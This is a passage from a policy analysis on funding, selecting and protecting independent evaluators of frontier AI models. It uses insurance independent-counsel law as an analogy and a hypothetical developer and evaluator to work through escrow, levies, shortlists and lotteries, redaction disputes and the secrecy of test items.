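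*Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends that audit firms avoid depending on any single client for a material share of their revenue. Other fields typically set the threshold at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. The paper adopts neither, because there are so few frontier developers that AI auditors may need a higher threshold. An evaluator that worked only for such developers would need ten clients paying equal fees to keep each at 10%, or seven to keep each below 15%.

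If Wren earns $4 million a year, Tolland's $500,000 is 12.5% of its revenue, which exceeds the stricter limit but not the looser one. An extra test for Tolland in the same year would raise the share to 22%.

*Frontier AI Auditing* called for progress towards other payment models by the end of 2026, because auditors may hope for repeat business even when their fee does not depend on the results. It lists options including payment by insurers, business customers, funds run by regulators and industry levies. It singles out payment by insurers or regulators as deserving particular attention, but recommends no single model because there is little evidence about how well any of them works.

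### Six ways to pay

| Method | Who controls the money | If the developer withdraws | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct payment, whatever the results | The developer, until it pays | The evaluator may have to sue for its fee | The developer decides who gets the next contract |
| Escrow | A neutral holder, under agreed terms | The evaluator can still collect the deposit | The deposit secures neither access nor future work |
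| Voluntary pooled fund | The fund's administrator | The fund keeps what it has but loses later contributions | Developers can leave |
| Levy run by a regulator | The regulator, or a body it oversees | The developer still owes the levy | It needs legislation |
| Payment by an insurer | The insurer | The developer may lose its cover | The insurer has little reason to look for losses it would not pay |
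| Donations, with developer money refused | The donors and the evaluator | The funding continues but access may end | Donations are unpredictable, and the developer keeps its other rights |

### Direct payment and escrow

Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting company, directly for evaluation. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks the money should come from pooled or government sources, but is paying directly because neither exists yet.

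Accenture also has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture is so big that Anthropic's payments are probably far less than 10% of its income, so it would easily meet a revenue benchmark. But Anthropic also wants evaluators to be operationally independent of the company they evaluate. A firm that has built much of its programming around Claude Code has a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic, and a revenue benchmark would not measure that dependence.

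Escrow removes the developer's control over a fee it has already promised. Tolland would deposit $500,000 with a neutral holder the day before Wren gets access. The holder might release $200,000 at the start, $150,000 when Wren hands over its evidence, and $150,000 when it submits its report. Kalkar and colleagues recommend milestones like these, and their test for accepting the work is whether qualified people did it and followed the agreed plan. Tolland's approval of the report should not be a milestone, because that would give Tolland another way to block the finding.

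The closest precedent they describe is Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about users' posts. Meta initially put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund the board for six years. Board members contract with the trust's legal entity instead of Meta, and nobody can end those contracts without the trustees' consent. Meta therefore cannot take its money back if it dislikes a ruling, but the board still depends on Meta for further contributions. Wren would be in a weaker position, because its deposit covers only five weeks of work.

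### A fund that developers share

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that frontier developers pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum would bring the first members together and provide the initial money. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. For the top companies, whose capital spending the paper puts at $19 billion to $100 billion, that would be about $10 million to $50 million.

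Each company would contribute 0.05%, which is $9.5 million on $19 billion and $50 million on $100 billion, so several companies together would raise much more. A contribution of $9.5 million would pay for nine level 2 assessments at $1 million each. Kalkar and colleagues cite an average of about two months between releases at the leading laboratories, or roughly six models a year. The smallest contribution could therefore cover all of a company's own releases, with some money left for administration and repeat tests.

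The choice of capital spending is more questionable. The $19 billion to $100 billion range appears to describe companies' total capital spending, while the formula counts only the part related to general-purpose AI. A developer that rents its computers from a cloud company might have little capital spending to count. A percentage of the total a developer spends on computing, whether it owns or rents the computers, would treat developers more equally.

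A shared fund could also run into antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Developers that jointly set an evaluation budget might keep it too small to find much, or agree not to hire an evaluator that had embarrassed one of them. They might also learn each other's release dates from the testing schedule. To avoid this, Koivula and Tlaie propose having an independent nonprofit run the fund, with input from industry and civil society. This should reduce the danger, because the companies would not need to discuss evaluators or schedules with each other. They would still have to agree on how much to contribute, unless a law set the amount.

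A developer is free to leave a voluntary fund. If one of five equal contributors left, the fund would lose a fifth of its income, and its evaluators might lose access to the company that most needed testing. Kalkar and colleagues see the same weakness in the International Accord, which charges clothing brands on a sliding scale for factory safety programmes but can charge only those that choose to sign.

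The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body that would both accredit and fund evaluators. A single body would be simpler, but an evaluator in a dispute with it could lose its accreditation and its income together. Kalkar and colleagues would house the fund inside the body that approves evaluators but give the fund separate governance.

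### A compulsory levy

Kalkar and colleagues want legislation to make contributions compulsory. Developers would pay in advance, and the fund could take legal action over unpaid fees. The rules would settle beforehand what happens to unused money and what happens if a company becomes insolvent.

Part of the fund would be a protected reserve for repeat tests and incidents. The fund would release this money on documented evidence of a problem, and neither the developers nor the original evaluator could veto the spending. A reserve like this could pay for the hospital group's second evaluator, so the group would not have to wait for Tolland to pay.

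Their American precedents are better evidence that a levy can raise money than that it can pay for evaluations. Public companies must pay fees to support the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees auditors, but the companies still hire and pay the auditors themselves. Drug companies' fees help pay for the Food and Drug Administration to review clinical trial results, not for independent outsiders to run the trials.

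A British arrangement is closer to what the hospital group needs. The Financial Conduct Authority can require an expert review of a financial firm at the firm's expense, and can appoint the reviewer itself. When it does, the firm pays for an expert it did not choose, as an insurer does under the Cumis rule.

A developer could avoid a levy only by leaving the market the law covers or falling below the law's threshold. But a legislature has to pass the law first, and the charge Illinois imposes on large developers does not fund audits.

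### Insurers and donors

An insurer that underestimates a risk loses money, which is why *Frontier AI Auditing* describes insurers as natural clients for auditors. But an insurer's loss stops at the policy limit. If Tolland has $500 million of cover, an accident that causes $50 billion of damage costs its insurer no more than one that causes $500 million. The insurer therefore has little reason to pay for research into how far the damage could exceed the limit.

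Koivula and Tlaie suggest that insurers could charge lower premiums to developers that undergo credible assessments. They acknowledge that this is harder for AI than for cars because AI's risks could be global, and they think strong liability laws would be needed to give developers the right incentives. Insurers are asking governments about excluding AI risks from their policies, and a developer without cover has no insurer to send an evaluator.

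A developer can't withhold a fee from an evaluator that, like METR, is funded by donations and refuses developers' money, but it may still control what the evaluator can publish. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could speed up other developers' work. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended significantly on redacted evidence.

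Evaluators can also refuse industry money only in part. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes and pilots AI audits, takes donations from non-executive employees and former employees of frontier developers, which METR's rules would partly forbid. Brundage explains in *The Launch of AVERI* that no donor provides most of its funding, and that five companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have offered it credits for using their models. Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropy too unpredictable and too small to support the whole field.

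### Testing the insurance rules on fees

The Cumis fee cap is based on the rates an insurer actually pays, so copying it into an evaluation agreement would produce odd results. If Tolland usually relied on a nonprofit that charged nothing, the cap would be zero. If Tolland paid in model credits, someone would have to value them.

Underpayment could also harm the patients who depend on the result. An insured can make up the difference between the insurer's rate and his lawyer's, and the hospital group could do the same for a second evaluator, but the patients could not. If nobody made up the difference, the evaluator would probably run fewer tests or allow the model fewer tokens. A low cap might therefore save Tolland money and make its model look safer.

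The nearest fair equivalent is the fee Tolland agreed to pay the evaluator it chose. Tolland offered Wren $500,000 for five weeks, so it could hardly object to paying a second evaluator the same amount for the same work. But a developer that expected to need a second evaluator might underpay the first to hold down the price of both. So the agreement should also set a minimum fee that covers an agreed number of days for each specialist plus the cost of computing. Security testers have an established market, so their daily rates could serve as a check. Tolland should supply access to its own model for free, because nobody else can sell it.

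Arbitration should transfer well to AI evaluation if the arbitrator deals only with money. An arbitrator can decide whether Wren's staff spent 40 days on the records system, but should not use a fee dispute to decide whether Wren's finding was correct. Only the disputed part of the fee should stay in escrow, so that Wren can keep working. *Frontier AI Auditing* also calls for arbitration that does not significantly delay the audit. Arbitrators should publish their reasons, with confidential details removed, so that the fee terms do not stay as unclear as the Cumis cap.

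A right to recover fees afterwards would be more dangerous. Tolland might claim that a fifth of Wren's work, worth $100,000, was outside the scope because Tolland's product does not let the model edit records. If the agreement borrowed the standard from *Buss*, Tolland would have to prove that the work related solely to record editing. That would be hard to prove, because the same 200 runs also tested the model's advice about doses.

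Wren would still have to defend itself, and the legal costs could exceed the $100,000. In *Hartford*, the California Supreme Court was not very worried that the threat of such a claim would compromise a lawyer's independence. But Wren is more vulnerable than a large law firm, and it could make a claim less likely by writing a gentler report, so the right to recover fees passes the control test. The agreement could let Tolland recover fees only for invented results or work that nobody did, and only within 60 days of the report. Tolland would then have a remedy for fraud, and an honest evaluator with accurate records would have little to fear.

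### What a guaranteed fee would protect

On day 20, Wren has an alarming finding and must decide whether to keep it in the report. A rough calculation shows how much the financial pressure on Wren would fall if Tolland guaranteed the fee. The probabilities are invented, because nobody has measured how developers respond to bad news.

- **This year's fee:** If Wren keeps the finding, there is a 30% chance that the dispute costs it half of its $500,000 fee. The expected loss is 30% of $250,000, or $75,000.
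- **Repeat business:** Wren hopes to run one test a year for Tolland over the next three years, worth $1.5 million in total. The chance of losing this work is 10% after a favourable report and 50% after an adverse one. The extra 40 percentage points cost Wren an expected $600,000.

Keeping the finding therefore costs Wren an expected $675,000. Putting the fee in escrow removes $75,000 of this, or 11%.

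| Assumptions | Expected loss of fee | Expected loss of repeat business | Share that escrow removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $75,000 | $600,000 | 11% |
| An adverse report raises the chance of losing repeat business to only 20% | $75,000 | $150,000 | 33% |
| The dispute carries a 60% chance of losing the whole fee | $300,000 | $600,000 | 33% |
| Wren counts lost profit on future work, at 20% of the fee | $75,000 | $120,000 | 38% |
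| The previous two changes together | $300,000 | $120,000 | 71% |

It matters a lot whether Wren's loss is measured as revenue or profit. If Tolland withholds this year's fee, Wren loses the whole fee, because it has already done the work and paid its staff. If Tolland cancels next year's test, Wren loses the fee but saves the cost of the test, provided it can move its staff to another client. An evaluator of frontier models has few other clients, so its true loss probably lies between the lost revenue and the lost profit.

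Under the original assumptions, escrow would remove more than half of the pressure only if an adverse report raised the chance of losing repeat business by less than five percentage points. If Wren counted only lost profit, the limit would be 25 points. A guaranteed fee helps most when the developer often withholds payment and the evaluator can easily find other work, and it helps very little when the developer pays its bills but never rehires its critics.

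Tolland could guarantee more than one fee by putting $2 million in escrow for this test and the next three. Wren could then publish the finding without losing any of that work. But Tolland would be stuck with Wren for three more years even if Wren did poor work, and Wren would start worrying about renewal again as the contract neared its end.

### Making withdrawal expensive

Tolland can still cancel the test, and losing a $500,000 deposit would hardly discourage it. If the upgrade is worth $10 million a month in sales, a two-day delay costs more than the deposit.

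An insurer that abandons a defence risks having to pay the judgment. Tolland doesn't face that risk, but its customers can make withdrawal expensive by writing a price cut into their contracts. The price could fall by 10% for as long as they use an upgrade without a completed evaluation. If Tolland's 40 customers each pay as much as the hospital group, they pay about $13 million a month in total. Tolland would then lose about $1.3 million a month, and its losses would exceed Wren's fee within two weeks. Courts may refuse to enforce a payment that simply punishes a breach of contract, so it would be safer to write the reduction as a lower price for an untested product.

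The lower price should apply to every major upgrade released without an evaluation, whether Tolland cancelled the test or never arranged one. Otherwise, Tolland could avoid the lower price by never hiring an evaluator. If Tolland had to remove Wren for leaking the model, the agreement could give Tolland a few weeks to find another evaluator before the lower price took effect.

The agreement must also define what counts as a completed evaluation. An alarming report should count, because Tolland would otherwise have a new reason to press for a reassuring one. A test should not count if Tolland withheld the access the evaluator needed. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to be able to report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so that a developer cannot pass by withholding information. *Frontier AI Auditing* goes further, recommending that auditors draw adverse inferences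 when a company refuses access without adequate justification. If Tolland cut Wren off on day 23, Wren should be able to publish that fact and its findings so far, and the price reduction should last until an evaluator finishes the test.

An insurer could add to the penalty for withdrawing by suspending cover for an untested model. But a price reduction or a suspended policy would have little effect on a developer that sells mainly to individual subscribers, or that uses a dangerous model only inside the company. For those developers, the law has to penalize withdrawal. A compulsory levy would keep the money available after the developer withdrew, but the evaluator would still need a regulator with the power to compel access.

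## Choosing the evaluator, sharing findings and settling disputes

If Tolland lists a right that passes the control test, the hospital group becomes entitled to a second evaluator, and someone has to choose that evaluator. Independent counsel is independent mostly because the insured picks the lawyer, who therefore doesn't have to please the insurer to get the case. Section 2860(a) of the California Civil Code also allows an insurance policy to set out a method for selecting the lawyer, so the insurer and the insured can agree on the method before anyone sues.

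The hospital group could choose the second evaluator itself if it only wanted private advice. A partisan choice is riskier for a published report, since even the forensic experts who weren't handpicked leaned towards their own side. Instead, a regulator, a neutral body, or Tolland and the hospital group together could choose the evaluator, or it could be drawn by lottery.

### Regulators, neutral bodies and lotteries

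The EU has a working procedure for a regulator to choose evaluators. When the European Commission wants outside experts to evaluate a model under Article 92 of the AI Act, it advertises for them. It can keep a standing list of experts and appoint people from it without another competition. The Commission must consider whether an expert has had recent contracts with developers, or shares owners, managers, staff or resources with one.

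The developer can object that an expert fails the legal criteria. To get the expert dismissed, it must prove this "manifestly and unequivocally", so expecting a harsh report is not enough.

Under the regulation, the Commission is also to consider whether an expert has worked for it before. The regulation gives no reason, but a good one would be that an evaluator can come to depend on repeat business from a regulator, just as it can from a developer. A regulator preparing to fine a company may prefer an evaluator who finds fault, while a government trying to attract investment in AI may want a favorable evaluation.

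The hospital group cannot use this procedure, because it covers only the Commission's own evaluations. A private agreement could let a neutral body choose the evaluator, such as the administrator of a pooled fund. The administrator could match the evaluator to the task, which here requires knowledge of both AI agents and hospital records. But the administrator would deal with the same few developers every year, and might come to favour evaluators who cause it no trouble.

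Choosing an evaluator by lottery avoids favouritism, but it requires enough eligible candidates. Suppose a list has eight accredited evaluators, of whom three can test a model inside a records system. If one of those three is Wren and another worked for Tolland last spring, only one candidate remains and a lottery is no use.

The best arrangement is probably for the neutral body to draw up a shortlist of evaluators suited to the particular test, then choose one of them by lottery. Tolland and the hospital group could object to a name only for a stated reason, such as a conflict of interest or a past leak. Giving each side a free veto would be simpler, but Tolland could use it to block the evaluator most likely to find a problem.

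The Alaska Supreme Court faced a similar question in *CHI of Alaska v. Employers Reinsurance*. The insured wanted its personal attorney to defend it, but the insurer doubted that the attorney had enough experience with such claims. The majority let the insured choose any reasonably competent lawyer. One justice would have let the insurer reject the insured's choice, but only on reasonable grounds. That rule suits evaluators better, because a developer may know of a real security problem that the hospital group does not.

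### Choosing by agreement, as in Florida

Florida makes some insurers agree on a lawyer with the insured. Under *Claims administration*, section 627.426 of the Florida Statutes (2023), an insurer that wants to rely on a coverage defence must notify the insured within 30 days of when it knew, or should have known, about that defence. It then generally has 60 days to do one of three things:

- refuse to defend
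- get the insured to sign an agreement preserving the insurer's rights, after full disclosure
- hire an independent lawyer who is acceptable to both sides, with a court setting the fee if they cannot agree on it

An insurer that does none of these loses the coverage defence. An opinion of the Florida District Courts of Appeal (2017) describes how a trial court barred GEICO, for this reason, from denying coverage.

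The rule covers fewer cases than its wording suggests. Florida's supreme court narrowed it in 1989, according to *The Dance of the Porcupines*, a Florida Bar Journal article by a lawyer who had represented an insurer in one of the cases it discusses. The rule applies only to defences that would take away coverage the insured otherwise has, such as late reporting of a claim. It would not help the party host, because his policy never covered deliberate injuries.

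If the two sides cannot agree on a lawyer, a Florida court will not appoint one. The insurer must get the insured's consent before the deadline, which gives the insured a lot of bargaining power. The article advises insurers to propose a lawyer and allow 10 to 15 days for an answer. If the insured objects, the insurer can ask him for three acceptable names and pick one. Insurers worry that the insured will insist on the lawyer who is already advising him in the coverage dispute with them.

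Tolland and the hospital group could also use the three-name method and finish in a few days. But deadlock would hurt the hospital group, because Tolland could keep rejecting names until the release date had passed. In Florida, deadlock hurts the insurer, which loses its coverage defence if the talks fail. The agreement could copy that penalty by making Tolland's listed rights lapse unless the parties agreed within five days, but the hospital group could then make them lapse by rejecting every name. If the parties instead had to draw a name from the shortlist by lot on the sixth day, neither would have a reason to stall.

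Joint choice has another weakness when the result affects people who have no say in the choice. Tolland and the hospital group might both want the upgrade launched on time, and so agree on an evaluator who is unlikely to delay it. In Florida, the lawyer both sides agree on has a professional duty to the insured, regardless of who made the choice. An evaluator has no comparable duty to patients unless the agreement creates one.

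### Leaving the choice with the payer, as in Washington and Hawaii

Washington lets the insurer choose the lawyer but imposes stricter duties on both. In the Washington Supreme Court's *Tank v. State Farm Fire and Casualty Co* (1986), Tank had assaulted another driver, Walker, in a supermarket car park. State Farm defended Tank under a reservation of rights, with one lawyer for him and another for itself. The trial judge found the assault intentional and awarded Walker about $16,000, which State Farm refused to pay. Tank sued State Farm for bad faith.

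The court held that an insurer defending under a reservation of rights owes the insured more than ordinary good faith. It must investigate the claim thoroughly, hire a competent lawyer whose only client is the insured, and keep the insured informed about coverage and the lawsuit, including settlement offers. It must not act in any way that shows more concern for its own money than for the insured's financial risk. The lawyer must be loyal to the insured and disclose conflicts of interest, realistic assessments of the case and every settlement offer.

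A version for evaluators would leave Tolland free to choose Wren. Tolland would have to give Wren enough time and access, and tell the hospital group about every change it requested to a draft. Wren would owe the hospital group an honest account and a warning about any conflict of interest.

These duties would be easy to adopt, but *Tank* shows how hard they are to enforce. Tank lost because he had no usable evidence that State Farm had breached its duties. His own defence lawyer's deposition might have helped, but it took place the day before the hearing and the court could not consider it. Walker also lost, because the court held that an injured third party cannot sue an insurer for breaching its duty of good faith to the insured. Patients probably could not sue for a breach either, unless the agreement gave them rights of their own.

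Hawaii relies even more on the lawyer's ethics. In *Finley v. Home Ins. Co* (1998), some businesses facing a wrongful termination suit had hired their own lawyer, and the organisation handling their insolvent insurer's claims then appointed two more. A lower appeals court had adopted a rule much like California's, under which the organisation might have had to pay for the first lawyer as well. The Supreme Court of Hawai`i reversed that decision and left the conflict "to the integrity of retained defense counsel".

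Nobody had accused the appointed lawyers of doing anything wrong. The court said that if the lawyers had done wrong, the insured could have sued them for malpractice, sued the insurer for bad faith, or asked a court to bar the insurer from denying coverage. An insured in Hawaii can also refuse the insurer's defence and hire a lawyer at his own expense, and the insurer must still pay a covered judgment. The hospital group could likewise pay for its own evaluator, but the evaluator would still need Tolland's permission to test the model before release.

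Hawaii's approach depends on professional discipline. A lawyer who lets the payer direct the defence breaks a binding rule of conduct and can be punished. AI evaluators need no licence that could be revoked, and AEF-1 is a voluntary standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation and check an audit by having someone else repeat it with the same access. Until a body like that exists, following Hawaii's rule would amount to trusting Wren. Washington's disclosure duties are worth adding to an evaluation agreement, but they are not a substitute for an evaluator that Tolland did not choose.

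### Qualifications when there are few evaluators

Section 2860(c) lets the insurer insist on a lawyer with five years' experience and malpractice insurance. Developers have as much reason as insurers to refuse someone inexperienced, and more reason to worry about security, because an evaluator may handle a version of the model without safeguards. But a five-year rule would exclude even METR, whose list of evaluations starts in March 2023.

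The agreement could instead require evidence of similar past work and name the people who will do the evaluation. It should also set security standards. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) describe safeguards from other industries that would suit this, such as accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what each person's role requires, and rooms where evaluators read sensitive documents on site. They also warn that someone who evaluates several developers may unintentionally carry one company's know-how to another.

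The equivalent of malpractice insurance is harder to specify. An evaluator usually has far less money than a developer, and *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that the fear of being sued could make evaluators turn down the riskiest models. A sensible rule might require evaluators to carry enough insurance to cover a leak, but not all the harm the model itself could do.

Nobody has yet settled what qualifications an evaluator should have. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the EU's Code of Practice as asking for relevant technical expertise and strict security and confidentiality protocols. In June 2026, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) was still inviting experts to a workshop on what qualifications and independence to require. An agreement signed today therefore has to contain its own standards. The neutral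 body should write them before testing starts, because Tolland could otherwise write standards that only its preferred evaluator meets.

The shortage of evaluators limits all of these methods. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated that the specialist nonprofits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff between them. It put METR at 21 to 50 people and Apollo at 15 to 20. If Apollo has not grown since, the six people it is sending to OpenAI are 30% to 40% of its staff.

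But not everyone on a test needs to be a specialist in frontier AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests training academic researchers and letting unaccredited people do limited technical work, and notes that ordinary security testing is already a mature industry. For the hospital group, a security firm and a clinical pharmacist might do most of the work under one experienced evaluator. Shortlisting such teams would give the lottery more names to draw from.

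The parties should hold the draw as soon as Tolland lists its rights, so that the second evaluator can start its security checks before a dispute begins. Tolland could pay that evaluator a small fee to keep staff available. If the shortlist is empty, Tolland should have to give up the right that activated the trigger. Otherwise a shortage of evaluators would let Tolland keep both the right and the only evaluator.

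### Sharing the findings but not the test

Under section 2860(d), independent counsel and the insured must consult the insurer in good time and give it all information about the lawsuit except privileged material relevant to the coverage dispute. The party host's lawyer would send the insurer the witness statements and medical reports, but not the host's private admission that he was furious. If the insurer doubts that a document is privileged, a judge can read it privately and decide. Giving information to the insurer does not waive the privilege against anyone else.

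The second evaluator should likewise give Tolland its findings promptly, because only Tolland can fix the model. It should report any serious danger to patients to Tolland and the hospital group within a day. Sharing this information with them would not make it public, just as sharing information with the insurer does not give the injured guest a right to it.

The evaluator would withhold its private test items, much as a lawyer withholds a client's secrets. If Tolland had the 200 tasks from the records test, it could train its next model to pass them without making the model more honest about patients' records. But Tolland could fairly complain if it had no way to check the result. The evaluator could hand over a few complete examples, stop using them in future tests, and let a neutral reviewer inspect the rest privately.

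A test is hard to keep secret from the company that runs the model, because every question passes through its computers. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that developers promise not to view, keep or train on test questions and answers without the evaluator's consent. It also suggests planting distinctive data in the tests, which can later reveal whether a model was trained on them. This could expose a broken promise, but only once the test was no longer useful.

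### Letting the developer's own testers take part

Under section 2860(f), the insurer's lawyer and the insured's independent counsel may both take part in every aspect of the lawsuit, and they must exchange information as far as their duties to the insured allow. *Tank* shows how this exchange can work. Before the trial, State Farm's appointed lawyer sent his written assessment of the case to State Farm, Tank and Tank's personal attorney.

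Tolland's own testers could work alongside the second evaluator in much the same way. They know the system best, and could spot in minutes a broken tool that might delay an outsider by two days. They should answer questions, run their own tests on the same checkpoint, and publish a reply beside the report. They should not watch the evaluator's private tests or attend the meetings where it decides on its conclusions.

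Two teams may reach different results without either being wrong. Suppose the second evaluator finds altered records in 11 of 200 runs, while Tolland's team, using a harness that cannot edit records, finds none in 200. The hospital group needs both results, because the danger depends on whether the model can edit records.

Full participation suits evaluators less well than lawyers in one way. The host's two lawyers both want the jury to clear him, even if they disagree about what should happen if it doesn't, but Tolland's testers may want the second evaluator's finding dropped. The testers' suggestions should therefore go on the same written record as Tolland's comments on drafts.

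### A dispute procedure that fits a release

Section 2860 sends only fee disputes to arbitration, so it offers little help when Tolland says a finding is wrong or too dangerous to publish. Procedures from other settings tend to be too slow. When the European Commission is considering a fine, it must give the developer at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings. If Tolland received Wren's report on day 33 and had 21 days to answer, its answer could arrive on day 54, 12 days after the release. Florida's two deadlines can add up to 90 days, longer than the period from Wren's contract to the release.

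Tolland's agreement could use this timetable instead:

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 33 | Wren sends its complete draft to Tolland and a neutral reviewer |
| 35 | Tolland lists factual errors, with evidence, and passages it wants removed, with a security reason for each |
| 36 | Wren accepts or rejects each request and gives its reasons |
| 38 | The reviewer rules on any redactions still in dispute |
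| 39 | Tolland delivers its reply |
| 40 | Wren publishes the report, Tolland's reply and a notice of any unresolved dispute |
| 42 | Tolland releases the upgrade |

The second evaluator would follow the same steps with its own report.

**Correcting facts.** If Tolland shows that Wren tested an outdated checkpoint or counted one run twice, Wren should correct the mistake. If Tolland argues that a 6% rate of altered records is not serious, it is disputing a judgement, and the argument belongs in its reply. *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly recommends that companies have set opportunities to correct errors and respond, and that their objections be recorded so readers can see how the auditor dealt with them.

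**Ruling on redactions.** Before testing starts, the parties should appoint a reviewer who understands security. The reviewer would decide only whether a passage falls within the listed security grounds, and whether the report without it would mislead readers about the conclusion. The reviewer would not judge whether Wren's finding is right. The parties could also adopt a rule the European Commission uses for confidential documents. The Commission can require a company to justify each redaction and describe in general terms what it has removed, and may treat the information as not confidential if the company fails to do so.

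Two days is not long for a difficult ruling, so if the reviewer is unsure or late, Wren should publish the conclusion without the disputed detail, and the reviewer should finish the ruling within 30 days. Leaving out a passage by mistake is less harmful than publishing one by mistake, because the passage can be added next month, while a method of breaking into hospital records can't be recalled once it is public.

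**Announcing the dispute.** The notice on day 40 could say that Wren and Tolland disagree about a finding on the records system, that Wren stands by the finding, and that a ruling on two redacted passages is due by a certain date. The hospital group would then know not to rely on the upgrade for that purpose yet. Tolland would also gain much less by stalling, since it could no longer release the upgrade while the public assumed the evaluation had gone smoothly.

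Tolland could object that a notice would make a minor disagreement look like a scandal, or that Wren could use the threat of one to get its way. Both are possible, so the notice should cover only disputes that affect a conclusion and appear beside Tolland's reply.

The timetable takes seven days, which is longer than some entire evaluations. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues report that Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. When an evaluation is that short, the developer would have to provide the model earlier or let the procedure continue after the release. If the procedure continues, the notice should appear on release day, because customers will start using the model before the dispute is settled.
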